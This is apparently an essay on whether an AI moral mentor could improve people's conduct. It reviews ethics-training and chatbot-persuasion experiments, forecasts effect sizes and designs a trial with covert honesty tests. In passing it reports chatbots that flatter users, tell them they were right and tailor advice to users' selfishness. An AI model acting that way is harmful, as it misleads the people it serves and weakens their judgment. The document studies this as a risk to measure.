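Giubilini and Savulescu want their advisor to make up for three human failings: people lack information, make judgments that conflict with their own principles, and fail to do what they judge right. Most of their examples involve missing information. The woman with the cup, for example, already wants to recycle, as some students in the plagiarism experiment already wanted to hand in honest work. An advisor could help her a great deal and still do nothing for a student who knows the rule and copies anyway.

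### The results side by side

The table gives the main results from the eight cases, with two or more rows for some of them. Points are percentage points.

| Training | Outcome | Compared with | Effect | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven character programs | Ratings by children, parents and teachers | Usual schooling | 2 of 60 estimates significant | 3 years |
| KiVa in England and Wales | Pupils who said they were bullied | Usual schooling | About 2 points fewer | 1 year |
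| Meat ethics class, Riverside | Larger purchases with meat | Class on charity | 6.6 points fewer | 4 to 8 weeks for most |
| Talk on meat, Occidental | Meals with meat | Talk on inequality | 5.6 points fewer | 3 years |
| Adviser exam with more ethics | Recorded misconduct | Exam with less ethics | About a quarter less | 7 years or more |
| Plagiarism tutorial | Plagiarized papers | No tutorial | 2 points fewer | One semester |
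| Diversity course | Mentoring, recognition and calls to new hires | Course on listening | No overall change detected | 14 weeks |
| Honesty oaths | Income reported in a tax game | No oath | 3.9 points more | Same session |
| Twitter's prompt | Offensive replies | No prompt | 6.4% fewer | 6 weeks, with prompts still on |
| Headset story on homelessness | Petition signing | Written story | About 20 points more | Same day |
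| Chatbots on moral dilemmas | Judgments (a proxy) | Judgments beforehand | Over 0.8 standard deviations | 2 weeks |
| Chatbots seeking signatures | Petition signing | Neutral chat | 12.8 and 19.7 points more | Same session |
| Chatbot seeking donations | Share of a £1 bonus given | Neutral chat | 21.3 points more | None detectable after 4½ months |
| ChatGPT's advice on a gift | Share of a possible £97 prize | No advice | £4.60 less, not significant | Same session |

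People's answers to questions usually changed more than their conduct. Headset experiences raised people's intentions to help by 0.47 standard deviations but their actual helping by only 0.14. The diversity course made employees' attitudes more supportive but did not change, overall, whom they chose to mentor.

The chatbots that sought signatures broke this pattern. They raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, which is at least 0.26 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5. The same conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot's instructions. KiVa also broke the pattern. In its first Finnish trial, the gains in attitudes disappeared while bullying stayed lower. Besides trying to change minds, the chatbots asked supporters to sign, and KiVa's staff dealt with individual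 bullies. Conduct can apparently change more than opinion when people already accept the goal, or when someone steps in.

Training aimed at one specific act also tended to do better than training aimed at character. An oath about reporting income from the sorting task raised honesty more than the statement "I am an honest person", and a short plagiarism tutorial had a clearer effect than three years of character lessons. The adviser exam is a partial exception, because it covered a wide range of rules and advisers who had studied more of them also committed less fraud and theft, though all the rules concerned a single job. Being specific isn't enough, since the phishing lessons dealt with one act, seconds after the mistake, and reduced failures by only 2%. Specific acts are also easier to count, so researchers may have missed some benefits of broader programs.

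Effects were usually largest right after the training. Claude's effect on giving was undetectable after four and a half months, and the honesty oaths seem to have lost nearly half their benefit in little more than a minute. But the talk at Occidental still affected students' lunches in the third year, and the exam result persisted for at least seven years. The students and the advisers both faced the same kind of choice repeatedly soon after their lessons, which may have helped a new way of acting become routine, though neither study tested this. Nobody knows how often effects fade, because in four of the 14 rows the researchers stopped measuring on the day of the training.

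### From better judgment to better conduct

Supporters of AI mentors could fairly start a forecast from Basarkod and Cahill's average effect of g = 0.54, across 133 estimates of how much ethics lessons improved students' moral outcomes. Noetel and Basarkod found that discussion works better than lectures, which favors a system that converses.

Wu and Liu found a correlation of 0.24 between reasoning and ethical behavior. If it is entirely causal, a gain of 0.54 in reasoning would improve ethical behavior by 0.13 (0.54 × 0.24).

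Other studies suggest correlations below and above .24. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies covering 15,992 offenders and found a correlation of .20 between more mature moral thinking and less reoffending. *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* gives a correlation of .17 between moral identity and moral behavior when researchers observed the behavior instead of asking about it. *The association between moral identity and prosocial behavior among college students* surveyed 502 students and found a correlation of .29 between noticing moral issues and helping others. Students who noticed more also used excuses slightly more (a correlation of .14), so a mentor that helps people notice moral issues might not reduce their use of excuses. *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?* cites studies in which moral judgment explained 10% of the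 variation in moral conduct, which implies a correlation of about .32.

The next table applies these figures to the gain of 0.54 and to the average of 0.24 that Brown and colleagues found for character education.

| What was correlated with conduct | Correlation | Forecast from a gain of 0.54 | Forecast from a gain of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral identity, with observed behavior | .17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
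| Moral thinking, with reoffending | .20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Moral reasoning, with ethical behavior | .24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Noticing moral issues, with helping | .29 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Moral judgment, with moral conduct | .32 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Multiplying in this way is risky because, as *The Intention-Behavior Gap* warns, a correlation doesn't show what an intervention would achieve. We can roughly check the method using research on intentions, where psychologists have measured both the correlation with behavior and the effect of changing intentions in experiments. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of .53 between intention and behavior. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran collected, intentions rose by 0.66, so the method predicts a change in behavior of 0.35. The actual change was 0.36. The method was less accurate for the 11 exercise experiments, predicting 0.24 when the actual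 change was 0.15. It seems good enough for a rough forecast, at least for intentions.

The cases themselves provide a second check on the forecast. Of their effects on conduct that can be converted to standard deviations, many are close to 0.1: 0.09 for the oaths, 0.09 for all purchases in the first Riverside experiment, 0.12 at Occidental, 0.13 for the plagiarism tutorial, and 0.14 for helping after a headset experience. These programs worked in very different ways, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests the forecast is about the right size.

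The true effect could easily be smaller than 0.13. Some of the correlation between reasoning and conduct probably comes from schooling, income and other things that a mentor wouldn't change. If half of the correlation does, the forecast falls to 0.06. Small trials and selective publication may also have inflated the average of 0.54, and some students may have improved mainly at the kind of question they had practiced in their lessons. The teaching method matters too. Katsarov and colleagues found that science students gained significantly less from primarily intellectual deliberation than from practice that involved their emotions, which counts against a Socratic assistant that specializes in definitions and logic.

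A larger effect is possible if the mentor changes what people intend to do as well as what they think is right. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments, behavior changed a little over half as much as intentions did, so a 0.54 gain in intentions would predict a change in behavior of about 0.29. A mentor could also try to influence behavior without changing moral judgments, by supplying a missing fact or helping someone plan a difficult conversation, as the chatbots helped people plan how to sign a petition.

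Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, note that in experiments, people who have just done something good sometimes keep it up and sometimes slacken, as if they had earned a break. A donation prompted by a mentor could therefore make someone more or less generous the next day.

### Why AI might do better than the forecast

A leaflet or a one-hour course is a poor model for a system that could talk with someone every week for years. Brown and colleagues found larger effects for character programs that used mentoring, which fits the idea that a continuing relationship helps, but they also found larger effects for single sessions. The federal character programs lasted three years and produced little improvement, and the length of science ethics courses made no detectable difference to knowledge or judgment. More sessions should help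 if they let a person try something, report back and try again. Most of the long courses offered more lessons instead, so this has hardly been tested.

An AI can also fit its advice to the person, but the gains from this have been small so far. Giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share of people who said they followed its advice by only 4 percentage points, and tailored charity appeals beat general ones in only one of two experiments. Tailoring can also lead an AI to simply agree with the user. ChatGPT did this when it suggested much smaller gifts to users than it chose when researchers asked it directly. A mentor that adjusts to its users in this way will give selfish advice to selfish people.

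A mentor on a phone could be present at the moment of temptation, when a classroom lesson may be months old. Twitter's prompt shows that a well-timed interruption can change what people do, but Twitter could detect the insult before the user sent it. A student who has decided to copy an essay has no reason to open an app that will discourage her, so the mentor would have to monitor what she writes, which many people would refuse to allow. People also respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, as Twitter's users did.

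The best reason to expect an effect larger than the forecast of 0.13 is that donations rose 21 points after a chat with Claude. People could give between none and all of their bonus, so the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 and the effect was at least 0.43, more than three times the forecast. This shows that conversation with an AI can change conduct much more than the average lesson or oath does. But Claude pressed people to do one inexpensive thing that they could do on the spot. ChatGPT, which wasn't instructed to encourage giving, had no detectable effect on donations.

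Claude's effect on giving faded. The strongest reply supporters could make is probably that a mentor doesn't need a lasting effect if it is available for every decision. But good conduct would then depend on continued use, which is closer to Twitter's prompt than to moral enhancement in the sense of lasting improvement. The reply also assumes that people will keep talking to the mentor and keep listening to it.

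### Whether people would use it

In most of the chatbot experiments, researchers recruited people to talk with the chatbot and often paid them. A school or employer that offers a mentor would have to rely on people's interest or make using it compulsory. When the global company invited employees to take its diversity course, which took about an hour, only 27% started it.

*Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026) followed a chatbot for much longer. California State University, Northridge, randomly assigned about half of 8,708 new students to receive text messages from a chatbot called CSUNny. Staff wrote the messages, which reminded students about deadlines, pointed them to campus services and wished them luck in exams. If a student texted a question, the software looked for a match among university-approved answers and passed the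 question to a person if it found none. It didn't generate its own replies, so it was much more limited than a current chatbot.

No more than 4% of students opted out of the messages in any year, which Mata and colleagues take as a sign that students valued them. But ignoring a text takes less effort than unsubscribing, so the low opt-out rate is weak evidence that students read the messages. When a message invited a reply, about 5% of students answered on average, but one check-in before the spring semester got replies from nearly 46%, and surveys asking whether students planned to return in the fall got about 45%. Students are evidently more likely to answer when a question is easy and concerns their own plans.

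The reminders had large effects on simple tasks. Among students who hadn't yet registered for classes, those who got a text were 34 percentage points more likely to do so by mid-August. A month later the gap was only 2 points, because most of the others had registered too. Reminders about a summer program for students who needed extra preparation raised enrollment by 11 points and then 20.

Over four years, however, the chatbot had no detectable effect on retention, credits earned, grades, or on-time graduation. The trial had enough students that it could probably have detected a 3-point change in the graduation rate. A text can get someone to fill in a form they already meant to fill in, but passing a course takes months of work, and becoming more patient or honest does too for most people.

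The comparison isn't entirely fair to an AI mentor, since CSUNny seldom tried to start a conversation. In the final year, only 3% of its mass messages invited one. The university also sent fewer targeted messages, from 30 in the first year to fewer than five in the last, at least partly because staff had to collect the data for them from separate offices. A mentor that tailors its advice may have the same problem if it depends on an institution for information.

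Most students want to register for their classes and graduate. Fewer people feel they need help being good, so a moral mentor may hold users' attention less well than CSUNny did.

### A range of expected effects

A reasonable forecast is that people who regularly talk with an AI mentor about ethics will improve their everyday conduct by 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations within a few weeks, with 0.10 as the best single guess. An effect of 0.10 would, for example, reduce the share of students who copy from 45% to 40%. The forecast assumes that the mentor improves moral judgment about as much as existing lessons do, that judgment affects conduct about as strongly as the correlations imply, and that the comparison group spends the same time with an AI on another subject.

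Six months after people stop using the mentor, the effect is likely to be between 0 and 0.10, with a best guess of 0.05. The assumption that half of the effect fades is a compromise between Occidental, where the effect lasted, and the donation experiment, where it became undetectable.

The average effect on everyone offered a voluntary mentor would be much smaller than the effect on those who use it. If a quarter use it, about the share who began the diversity course, and the rest don't change, an effect of 0.10 among users becomes 0.025 overall. At a university with 20,000 students, about 250 fewer would copy, compared with 1,000 fewer if all of them used it. A compulsory mentor would reach more people, but some would click through it without paying attention, as hospital employees did with the phishing lessons.

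A mentor instructed to press for one easy, specific act could have a much larger effect the same day, of 0.25 to 0.45 or more, if the petition and donation results carry over. The effect could also be negative. A mentor trained to please its users may tell them they were right, and people were less willing to apologize after that kind of conversation.

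## Experiments that could test an AI moral mentor

The forecast for an AI moral mentor is calculated from results for other kinds of training. Researchers could replace that forecast with direct evidence by running a trial that gives people an actual AI mentor for months and then records what they do.

Researchers could recruit adults from an online panel, whose members are paid small sums to take part in many unrelated studies. Members often get payments and requests from unfamiliar teams, so a test of honesty in June need not remind them of a chatbot they started using in May.

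### Four groups

Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four groups for six months. The first group spends about 15 minutes twice a week with an AI mentor that asks about decisions they are facing, questions their reasons, helps them plan what to do and later asks how it went. The second group spends the same amount of time with the same AI model, but it coaches them on sleep and exercise. The third group reads the mentor's cases, arguments and advice as text. The fourth group discusses the same material online, ten people at a time, with a trained leader.

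| Mentor compared with | What the difference measures | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on sleep and exercise | The value of talking about ethics in particular | Whether a leaflet would do as well |
| The same content as text | The value of conversation, including answers to objections and advice fitted to the person | Whether a human could do it better |
| Human-led discussion | Whether the mentor could replace a seminar | Whether any gap comes from the leader, the other members or the format |

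The comparison with the other chatbot matters most, and it is fair only if both conversations are similarly personal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,028 British adults who talked with an AI every weekday for four weeks. People who discussed emotional and personal matters relied on it more than people who discussed government policy, by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. If the control chatbot talked about politics, part of the mentor's apparent effect could come from the more intimate conversation. Sleep coaching is a better control topic because it also deals with a person's own habits but rarely raises a moral question.

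A mentor trial could easily add a group that uses no chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. The AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, while the no-AI group only filled in the first and last surveys. In a mentor trial, such a group would show whether coaching on sleep changes conduct by itself, but it couldn't replace the control chatbot.

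The text is a fair comparison only if it contains what the mentor teaches. In *AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) plan a trial in rural China that compares a parenting chatbot with a booklet and with no guidance. They trained the chatbot on the booklet's material, so the two differ mainly in how parents get the advice.

The comparison with human-led discussion is harder to interpret because an AI can write much more than a person in the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by limiting one AI to their debaters' message length and speed, about 92 seconds per reply. Limiting the mentor in the same way would show whether its results depend on how much it writes.

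Developers replace their models every few months, so a year-long trial that keeps its original model will produce results about an obsolete one. Updating the model changes the treatment partway through the trial, but updating both chatbots on the same day at least keeps the comparison fair.

### Tests that nobody connects with the mentor

Someone who has talked about ethics for months will recognize a questionnaire on honesty as a test, so the main outcomes should be measured in situations that look ordinary. In one, the panel pays each person £5 too much for an unrelated survey, then sends a message that states the correct amount and asks whether it arrived. *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?* (Potters and Stoop, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.31 between cheating in a laboratory game and keeping quiet about the extra money, among students who were overpaid in this way after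 the game.

To test whether people keep promises, another organization offers them £3 to check a page of text for errors by a certain Sunday. It pays those who accept in advance, so only their promise obliges them to do the work. Months later, a charity with no visible link to the researchers asks all participants for a small donation.

Each person gets the three tests in random order, one after one month, one after six months and one after twelve. Giving everyone all three tests each time would be more precise. If the results of the three tests correlate at about 0.31, averaging them would cut the number of people needed by almost half. But each person would then face nine odd events in a year, which would make many people suspicious.

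A test of an AI moral mentor should measure what people do, because what they say they would do can be a poor guide. In *Why (field) experiments on unethical behavior are important*, Alem, Eggert and colleagues (2016) asked 225 Tanzanian farmers what they would do if they received a mobile payment by mistake, and 67% said they would return at least some of it. More than a year later, the researchers sent each farmer about $12, more than four days of household spending, with a message asking for it back. Only about 35% returned any. The survey had described a much larger sum, which may explain part of the gap. But the farmers' answers were also a weak predictor of who would return the money. Among those who had said they would return everything, 37% returned the requested amount, compared with 30% of those who had said they would keep it all, a difference that could easily be chance.

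The researchers should first test the amounts of money and the wording on people outside the main experiment, because both affect honesty. In Tanzania, 24% returned money after a neutral request and 43% after the sender offered to let them keep a quarter of it. In *A field experiment on dishonesty* (2021), Czech restaurants gave 219 customers too much change, and a larger error raised the share who returned the excess by 21.7 percentage points. In an experiment described by The Economist, researchers handed in "lost" wallets in 40 countries, and people tried to return 51% of those that contained money and 40% of those that didn't. A starting rate near 50% is therefore realistic and leaves room for conduct to get better or worse.

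Returning money takes some effort, so a person who never opens the message will keep it and look dishonest. The researchers should therefore separate people who reply falsely from people who don't reply. Random assignment spreads careless readers evenly across the groups, but they still make any effect of the mentor harder to detect.

### Taking the mentor away

After the six-month test, a randomly chosen half of the mentor group loses access to the mentor. The other half keeps it until the final test at twelve months. The table gives four hypothetical results for the share of people who return an overpayment in the final test.

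| Never had the mentor | Lost it after six months | Still have it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% | People have changed and no longer need the mentor |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | The mentor works as a prompt |
| 50% | 52.5% | 55% | Half of the effect lasts without it |
| 50% | 47% | 55% | People have come to depend on it and do worse alone than if they had never used it |

A trial that tested people only while they had the mentor would show the same 5-point benefit in all four rows. A school that wants to form its students' character should care about how the rows differ, while an employer that plans to keep the mentor running may not.

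The researchers should also take the sleep coach away from half of its users, because losing a chatbot can affect people whatever it talked about. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person, although most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks. People who lose a mentor may likewise start talking to friends about hard decisions, which could improve or worsen their conduct. To test fairly for lasting change, the researchers should compare people who lost the mentor with people who lost the sleep coach.

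Zhao and colleagues asked even the control group to stop using AI for a day. Everyone therefore had to be willing to give it up, so participants were less likely to quit the study because of their assigned group or to guess what the researchers hoped to find. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants during the break.

Blocking all AI for six months would be unreasonable, since many people need it for work, so some people will replace the lost mentor by asking another chatbot for moral advice. They will seem to have changed when they have only switched tools. Researchers can ask about this, but they should check the answers against usage records where people agree to share them. Two weeks after the break in Zhao's trial, the people who had stopped for longer reported using AI much less than the others, but the records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

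### How many people the trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / Δ²

Here p is the share of people who behave well without the mentor, and Δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a difference of that size, if it exists, at 80% (the trial's power). With p = 0.50 and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group.

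This assumes that everyone in the mentor group uses the mentor. If only 40% do and the others don't change, a 5-point effect on users becomes an average effect of 2 points across the group. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so each group now needs 9,800 people.

Chu and colleagues plan to estimate the effect on users by treating the random assignment as what statisticians call an instrument. This keeps the benefit of randomization, which would be lost by comparing only users with the control group. In its simplest form, the method divides the average effect on everyone offered the mentor by the share who used it, so 2 points divided by 0.4 gives 5 points. It works as long as the offer itself doesn't change anyone who ignores it. But the division also makes the margin of error 2.5 times as large, so the trial still needs 9,800 people per group.

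Dropout raises the required sample size further. If a fifth of participants leave, the researchers have to divide the sample size by 0.8. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals also reduces precision, because classmates resemble and influence one another. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people measured in each class and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 25 students per class and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is 1.48.

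| People needed per group | Everyone uses the mentor | 40% use it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals assigned, nobody leaves | 1,570 | 9,800 |
| Individuals assigned, a fifth leave | 1,960 | 12,250 |
| Whole classes assigned, a fifth leave | 2,900 | 18,130 |

The parenting trial in China has 26 classes in each group, with an average of 32 children per class. Under the same assumptions, and with no dropouts, a mentor trial of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. In the panel trial, the correction applies to the discussion groups even though the trial randomizes people individually. The wide gaps in pledging between discussion groups at Riverside suggest that a group's leader and members can matter a great deal.

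More than a fifth of the participants may drop out over a year. In Kirk's trial, 89% of people completed the month, but in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who used the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 participants answered again about a year later. At that rate, a trial would have to recruit about 4,200 people for 1,570 to finish.

Unequal dropout between groups is a bigger problem than high dropout. At Zhao's follow-up, 76% of the two-week group answered, compared with 66% of the control group. Chu and colleagues plan to handle such gaps with Lee bounds, a method that removes the surplus people from the group that kept more of them, assuming first that they were the best behaved and then that they were the worst. Suppose a mentor trial had the same dropout rates as Zhao's, and 55% of the remaining mentor users returned an overpayment. The corrected share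 could lie anywhere between 48% and 64%, a range too wide to detect a 5-point effect. An overpayment also reaches people who have stopped answering surveys, so a trial that relies on it can avoid much of this problem.

The withdrawal stage needs the most participants. If half of a 5-point effect remains six months after people lose the mentor, the trial has to detect a 2.5-point difference, which takes about 6,270 people per group. Splitting both chatbot groups in half would create four groups, requiring about 25,000 people in total. The comparisons with text and human discussion could need groups just as large, since both may produce part of the mentor's effect.

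Running the trial in stages would make sense. Researchers could begin with the two chatbot groups, 1,960 people in each, pay them to take part in the conversations, and test them after a month. If the mentor makes no difference even to people paid to use it, there is little reason to recruit thousands more to test for a lasting effect. If it does make a difference, the next stage can offer it without payment and measure how many people use it. However, a mentor whose benefits take many months to appear would fail the first stage.

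### When another design fits better

Testing a mentor that interrupts people at moments of temptation takes far fewer participants. Each time the software detects, say, an angry email, it randomly either interrupts or stays silent. With 200 people and 50 such moments each, researchers have 10,000 decisions to compare, and each person serves as their own control. Teng and colleagues similarly had each participant talk with both their persuasive chatbot and the control chatbot, in random order. But randomizing individual interruptions can't detect lasting improvement. If Monday's interruption teaches a man to cool down before he writes, he will also behave better on Tuesday when the mentor stays silent, so the interruptions will look useless.

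If everyone already has access to the tool, for instance because a phone company has built it in, researchers can't withhold it, but they can invite a random half of users to try it. This design needs very large samples. If the invitation raises use from 10% to 30%, only a fifth of the invited group uses the tool because of it, so a 5-point effect on those people becomes an average of 1 point across the group. Detecting that takes about 39,200 people per group. The invitation also has to be neutral, because a message about becoming a better person could affect conduct by itself.

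Randomizing whole schools or classes makes sense when the training works partly through other people. A child who learns to defend victims of bullying also helps classmates who never used the mentor, and if those classmates are the control group, the mentor will look less effective than it is. Chu and colleagues included a way to measure such spillovers in their trial, which also sends some parents text messages about parenting. In half of the classes, about three-quarters of parents get messages, and in the other half about two-fifths do. Comparing the parents who get no messages across the two groups of classes shows whether the advice spreads.

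A developer still deciding how the mentor should behave may want to test many versions at once. Kirk and colleagues compared five levels of friendliness, two kinds of topic, and an AI with or without memory of earlier chats, for a total of 20 combinations. Each combination had only about 100 people, but the comparison between topics could use all 2,028, with about half assigned to each kind. This design is efficient when the effect of each feature depends little on the others. The version that scores best usually does so partly by luck, as the best honesty oath probably did, so the developer should test it again on new people.

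### What counts as better conduct

The main outcomes should be acts that people agree are wrong, such as keeping a stranger's money, which people can condemn even if they disagree about euthanasia or eating meat. Researchers can check that people do agree. In *Mis-Nudging Morality*, people paid themselves from a bowl of money, and a separate experiment confirmed that people consider it a violation to take more than the standard wage. The donation request is less clear-cut, since someone who gives nothing may be supporting a sick parent. Breaking a promise is closer to an agreed wrong, although it can be hard to tell whether someone acted in bad faith or forgot.

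This standard covers too little. No panel could test much of what makes up a decent life, such as patience with a difficult colleague. Widely shared moral views have also sometimes been badly mistaken. At the other extreme, Häggström (2026), in *Does moral philosophy work?*, jokingly proposes paying random employees of OpenAI or Anthropic to read either Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* or a placebo philosophy book, then counting how many resign and blow the whistle within six months. Only people who share his view of those companies would consider more such resignations an improvement.

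Another standard is the person's own goals. Before being randomly assigned to groups, participants write down two or three ways in which they want to behave better, such as visiting a grandmother every week or no longer shouting at the children. The researchers later find out who succeeded. This method respects differences in values, and it suits the advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu describe, which starts from the user's own principles. But some people will choose easy or bad goals. A good mentor might also persuade a user to drop a goal, which would count as a failure in the trial. Writing the goals down beforehand at least prevents people from changing them afterwards to fit what they did.

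The people affected by the behavior can also judge it. In the first survey in Chu's trial, parents considered nine situations that call for discipline and said, on average, that they would talk things through in more than six and punish in about one. Their children reported nearly eight instances of verbal abuse or physical punishment in the previous semester. Parents and children may both have misremembered, but surveying only the parents would not have revealed the conflict between their accounts.

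In a mentor trial, each participant could name a housemate, relative or colleague who agrees to rate them several times without knowing the participant's group. These raters have their own interests, so a man who stops covering for a dishonest friend will probably get a worse rating from that friend. The trial also can't collect ratings from strangers, animals or future generations.

The main test of the mentor should therefore be whether its users commit fewer agreed wrongs, because people can accept that result whatever their moral theory. The other two standards are useful as checks. If mentor users return more overpayments but their families find them harder to live with, the mentor needs more work before anyone recommends it.

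### Harms to measure

A moral mentor deals with personal decisions, so users may come to rely on it for more than it can give. Kirk and colleagues measured how sad people felt when conversations ended, how much they relied on the AI, and whether they would spend extra time at the end of the study saying goodbye to it. 44% of them did say goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, although people weren't randomly assigned to the longer program. People who talked to the friendlier versions of the AI became more interested in future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better.

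Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their attachment to the AI grew while their enjoyment of it fell. Random ups and downs would put many people in this category. Attachment rose in about 68% of participants and enjoyment fell in about 41%, so 28% would have shown both if the two changes were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. A mentor trial should likewise report dependence as a difference from the control chatbot.

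Researchers can simply ask people before and after the trial whom they would turn to with a personal problem, as *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) did in a trial with 28 days of conversations. They can also measure conduct in the withdrawal stage. If people behave worse without the mentor than those who never had it, using it has left them worse off.

Software that discusses a user's virtues particularly risks making the user self-righteous. The flattering chatbot that Cheng and colleagues tested made people surer that they were in the right, and people trusted it more than the frank one. In a mentor trial, researchers can compare how considerate people say they are with how considerate their housemates find them. If the self-ratings rise and the housemates' ratings don't, the mentor has improved only people's opinion of themselves. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic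 engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found no evidence of inflated self-perception after people used a mental-health chatbot for four weeks. However, the study had no control group, and its researchers acknowledge that the changes they did find could reflect natural recovery or regression to the mean.

A mentor with millions of users could also make their moral opinions more alike. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant considered a choice categorically wrong until an AI argued that the situation was ambiguous and that saving five people could be right. One such change is harmless and may be an improvement, but if a whole society heard the same argument from the same source, fewer people would notice a mistake in it.

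An average can hide this effect. Suppose people rate the wrongness of euthanasia from 1 to 9, and the average is 5 both before and after six months with a mentor. If the standard deviation has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5, and the control group's hasn't, the mentor has drawn people toward the middle. Teng's chatbot would tend to do this by design. The researchers should therefore compare the spread of opinions on disputed questions as well as the averages. They should test factual questions separately, because some convergence is welcome, such as when people drop a false belief about what a law says.

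### Observing people without telling them

Tests of honesty work only if people don't recognize them, so researchers have to mislead people who trusted them enough to join. Alem and colleagues linked farmers' survey answers to their later conduct without asking for consent. They argued that the moral conflict was mild and the link necessary. They set the supposedly mistaken payment at a fifth of the sum they had asked about in the survey, partly to avoid giving the farmers a more severe dilemma. A university research board approved the experiment. Afterwards the researchers deleted the phone numbers and never contacted the farmers again, so the farmers presumably never learned that the payment was a test.

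A mentor trial can do better because its participants sign up in advance. The consent form can explain that researchers will observe some of their everyday choices without notice over the next year, that these choices will involve only small sums or short tasks, and that the researchers will fully explain the tests at the end. Participants can then have their data deleted, and they don't have to return any money they kept. Nobody outside the research team, especially an employer or a school, should learn how a particular person behaved. The housemates and colleagues who provide ratings need to consent too.

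The warning will make some people more careful, and it could affect the groups differently. A person who has spent months discussing honesty may be quicker to suspect that an overpayment is a test than one who has discussed sleep. The researchers can ask everyone at the end which events they thought were tests, and check whether the result holds among people who suspected nothing. This check is imperfect because the mentor may influence who becomes suspicious. A better check is to omit the warning for a small random group, if an ethics board allows it, and see whether the mentor's effect is different.

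### Deciding in advance what the results will mean

With four groups, three tests, three dates and a list of harms, researchers testing a mentor could easily find something that looks like success. Chu's trial is a good model for preventing this. Its analysis plan is dated February 2026, after the parents had finished using the chatbot but before the researchers expected the final data. The plan sorts the outcomes into main, intermediate and other, specifies the equations, corrects for testing many outcomes, and lists the subgroups the researchers will examine. It also states that they expect the chatbot to do better than the booklet, so readers will know if they are wrong. Researchers testing a mentor should file their plan even earlier, before the first conversation.

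The plan is less convincing where Chu and colleagues say that benefits concentrated among the parents who use the chatbot most will confirm that the chatbot caused those benefits, and that parents weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The heaviest users may also be the parents most eager to improve or to please. The school test scores in the same trial are better protection against flattering answers, because parents' answers can't change the scores.

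The researchers also state in the plan what they will conclude if the chatbot fails. If parents know more but act the same, the problem lies in putting advice into practice. If parents say they act differently but their children are no better off, the new habits may not matter much to the children. Researchers testing a moral mentor can plan their interpretations in the same way. If few people use the mentor, a null result provides little evidence about what it could do for people who would use it. If people use it and reason better but keep the overpayment, the mentor has the same weakness as much of the training before it, and its developers should work on temptation and excuses instead of adding better arguments.
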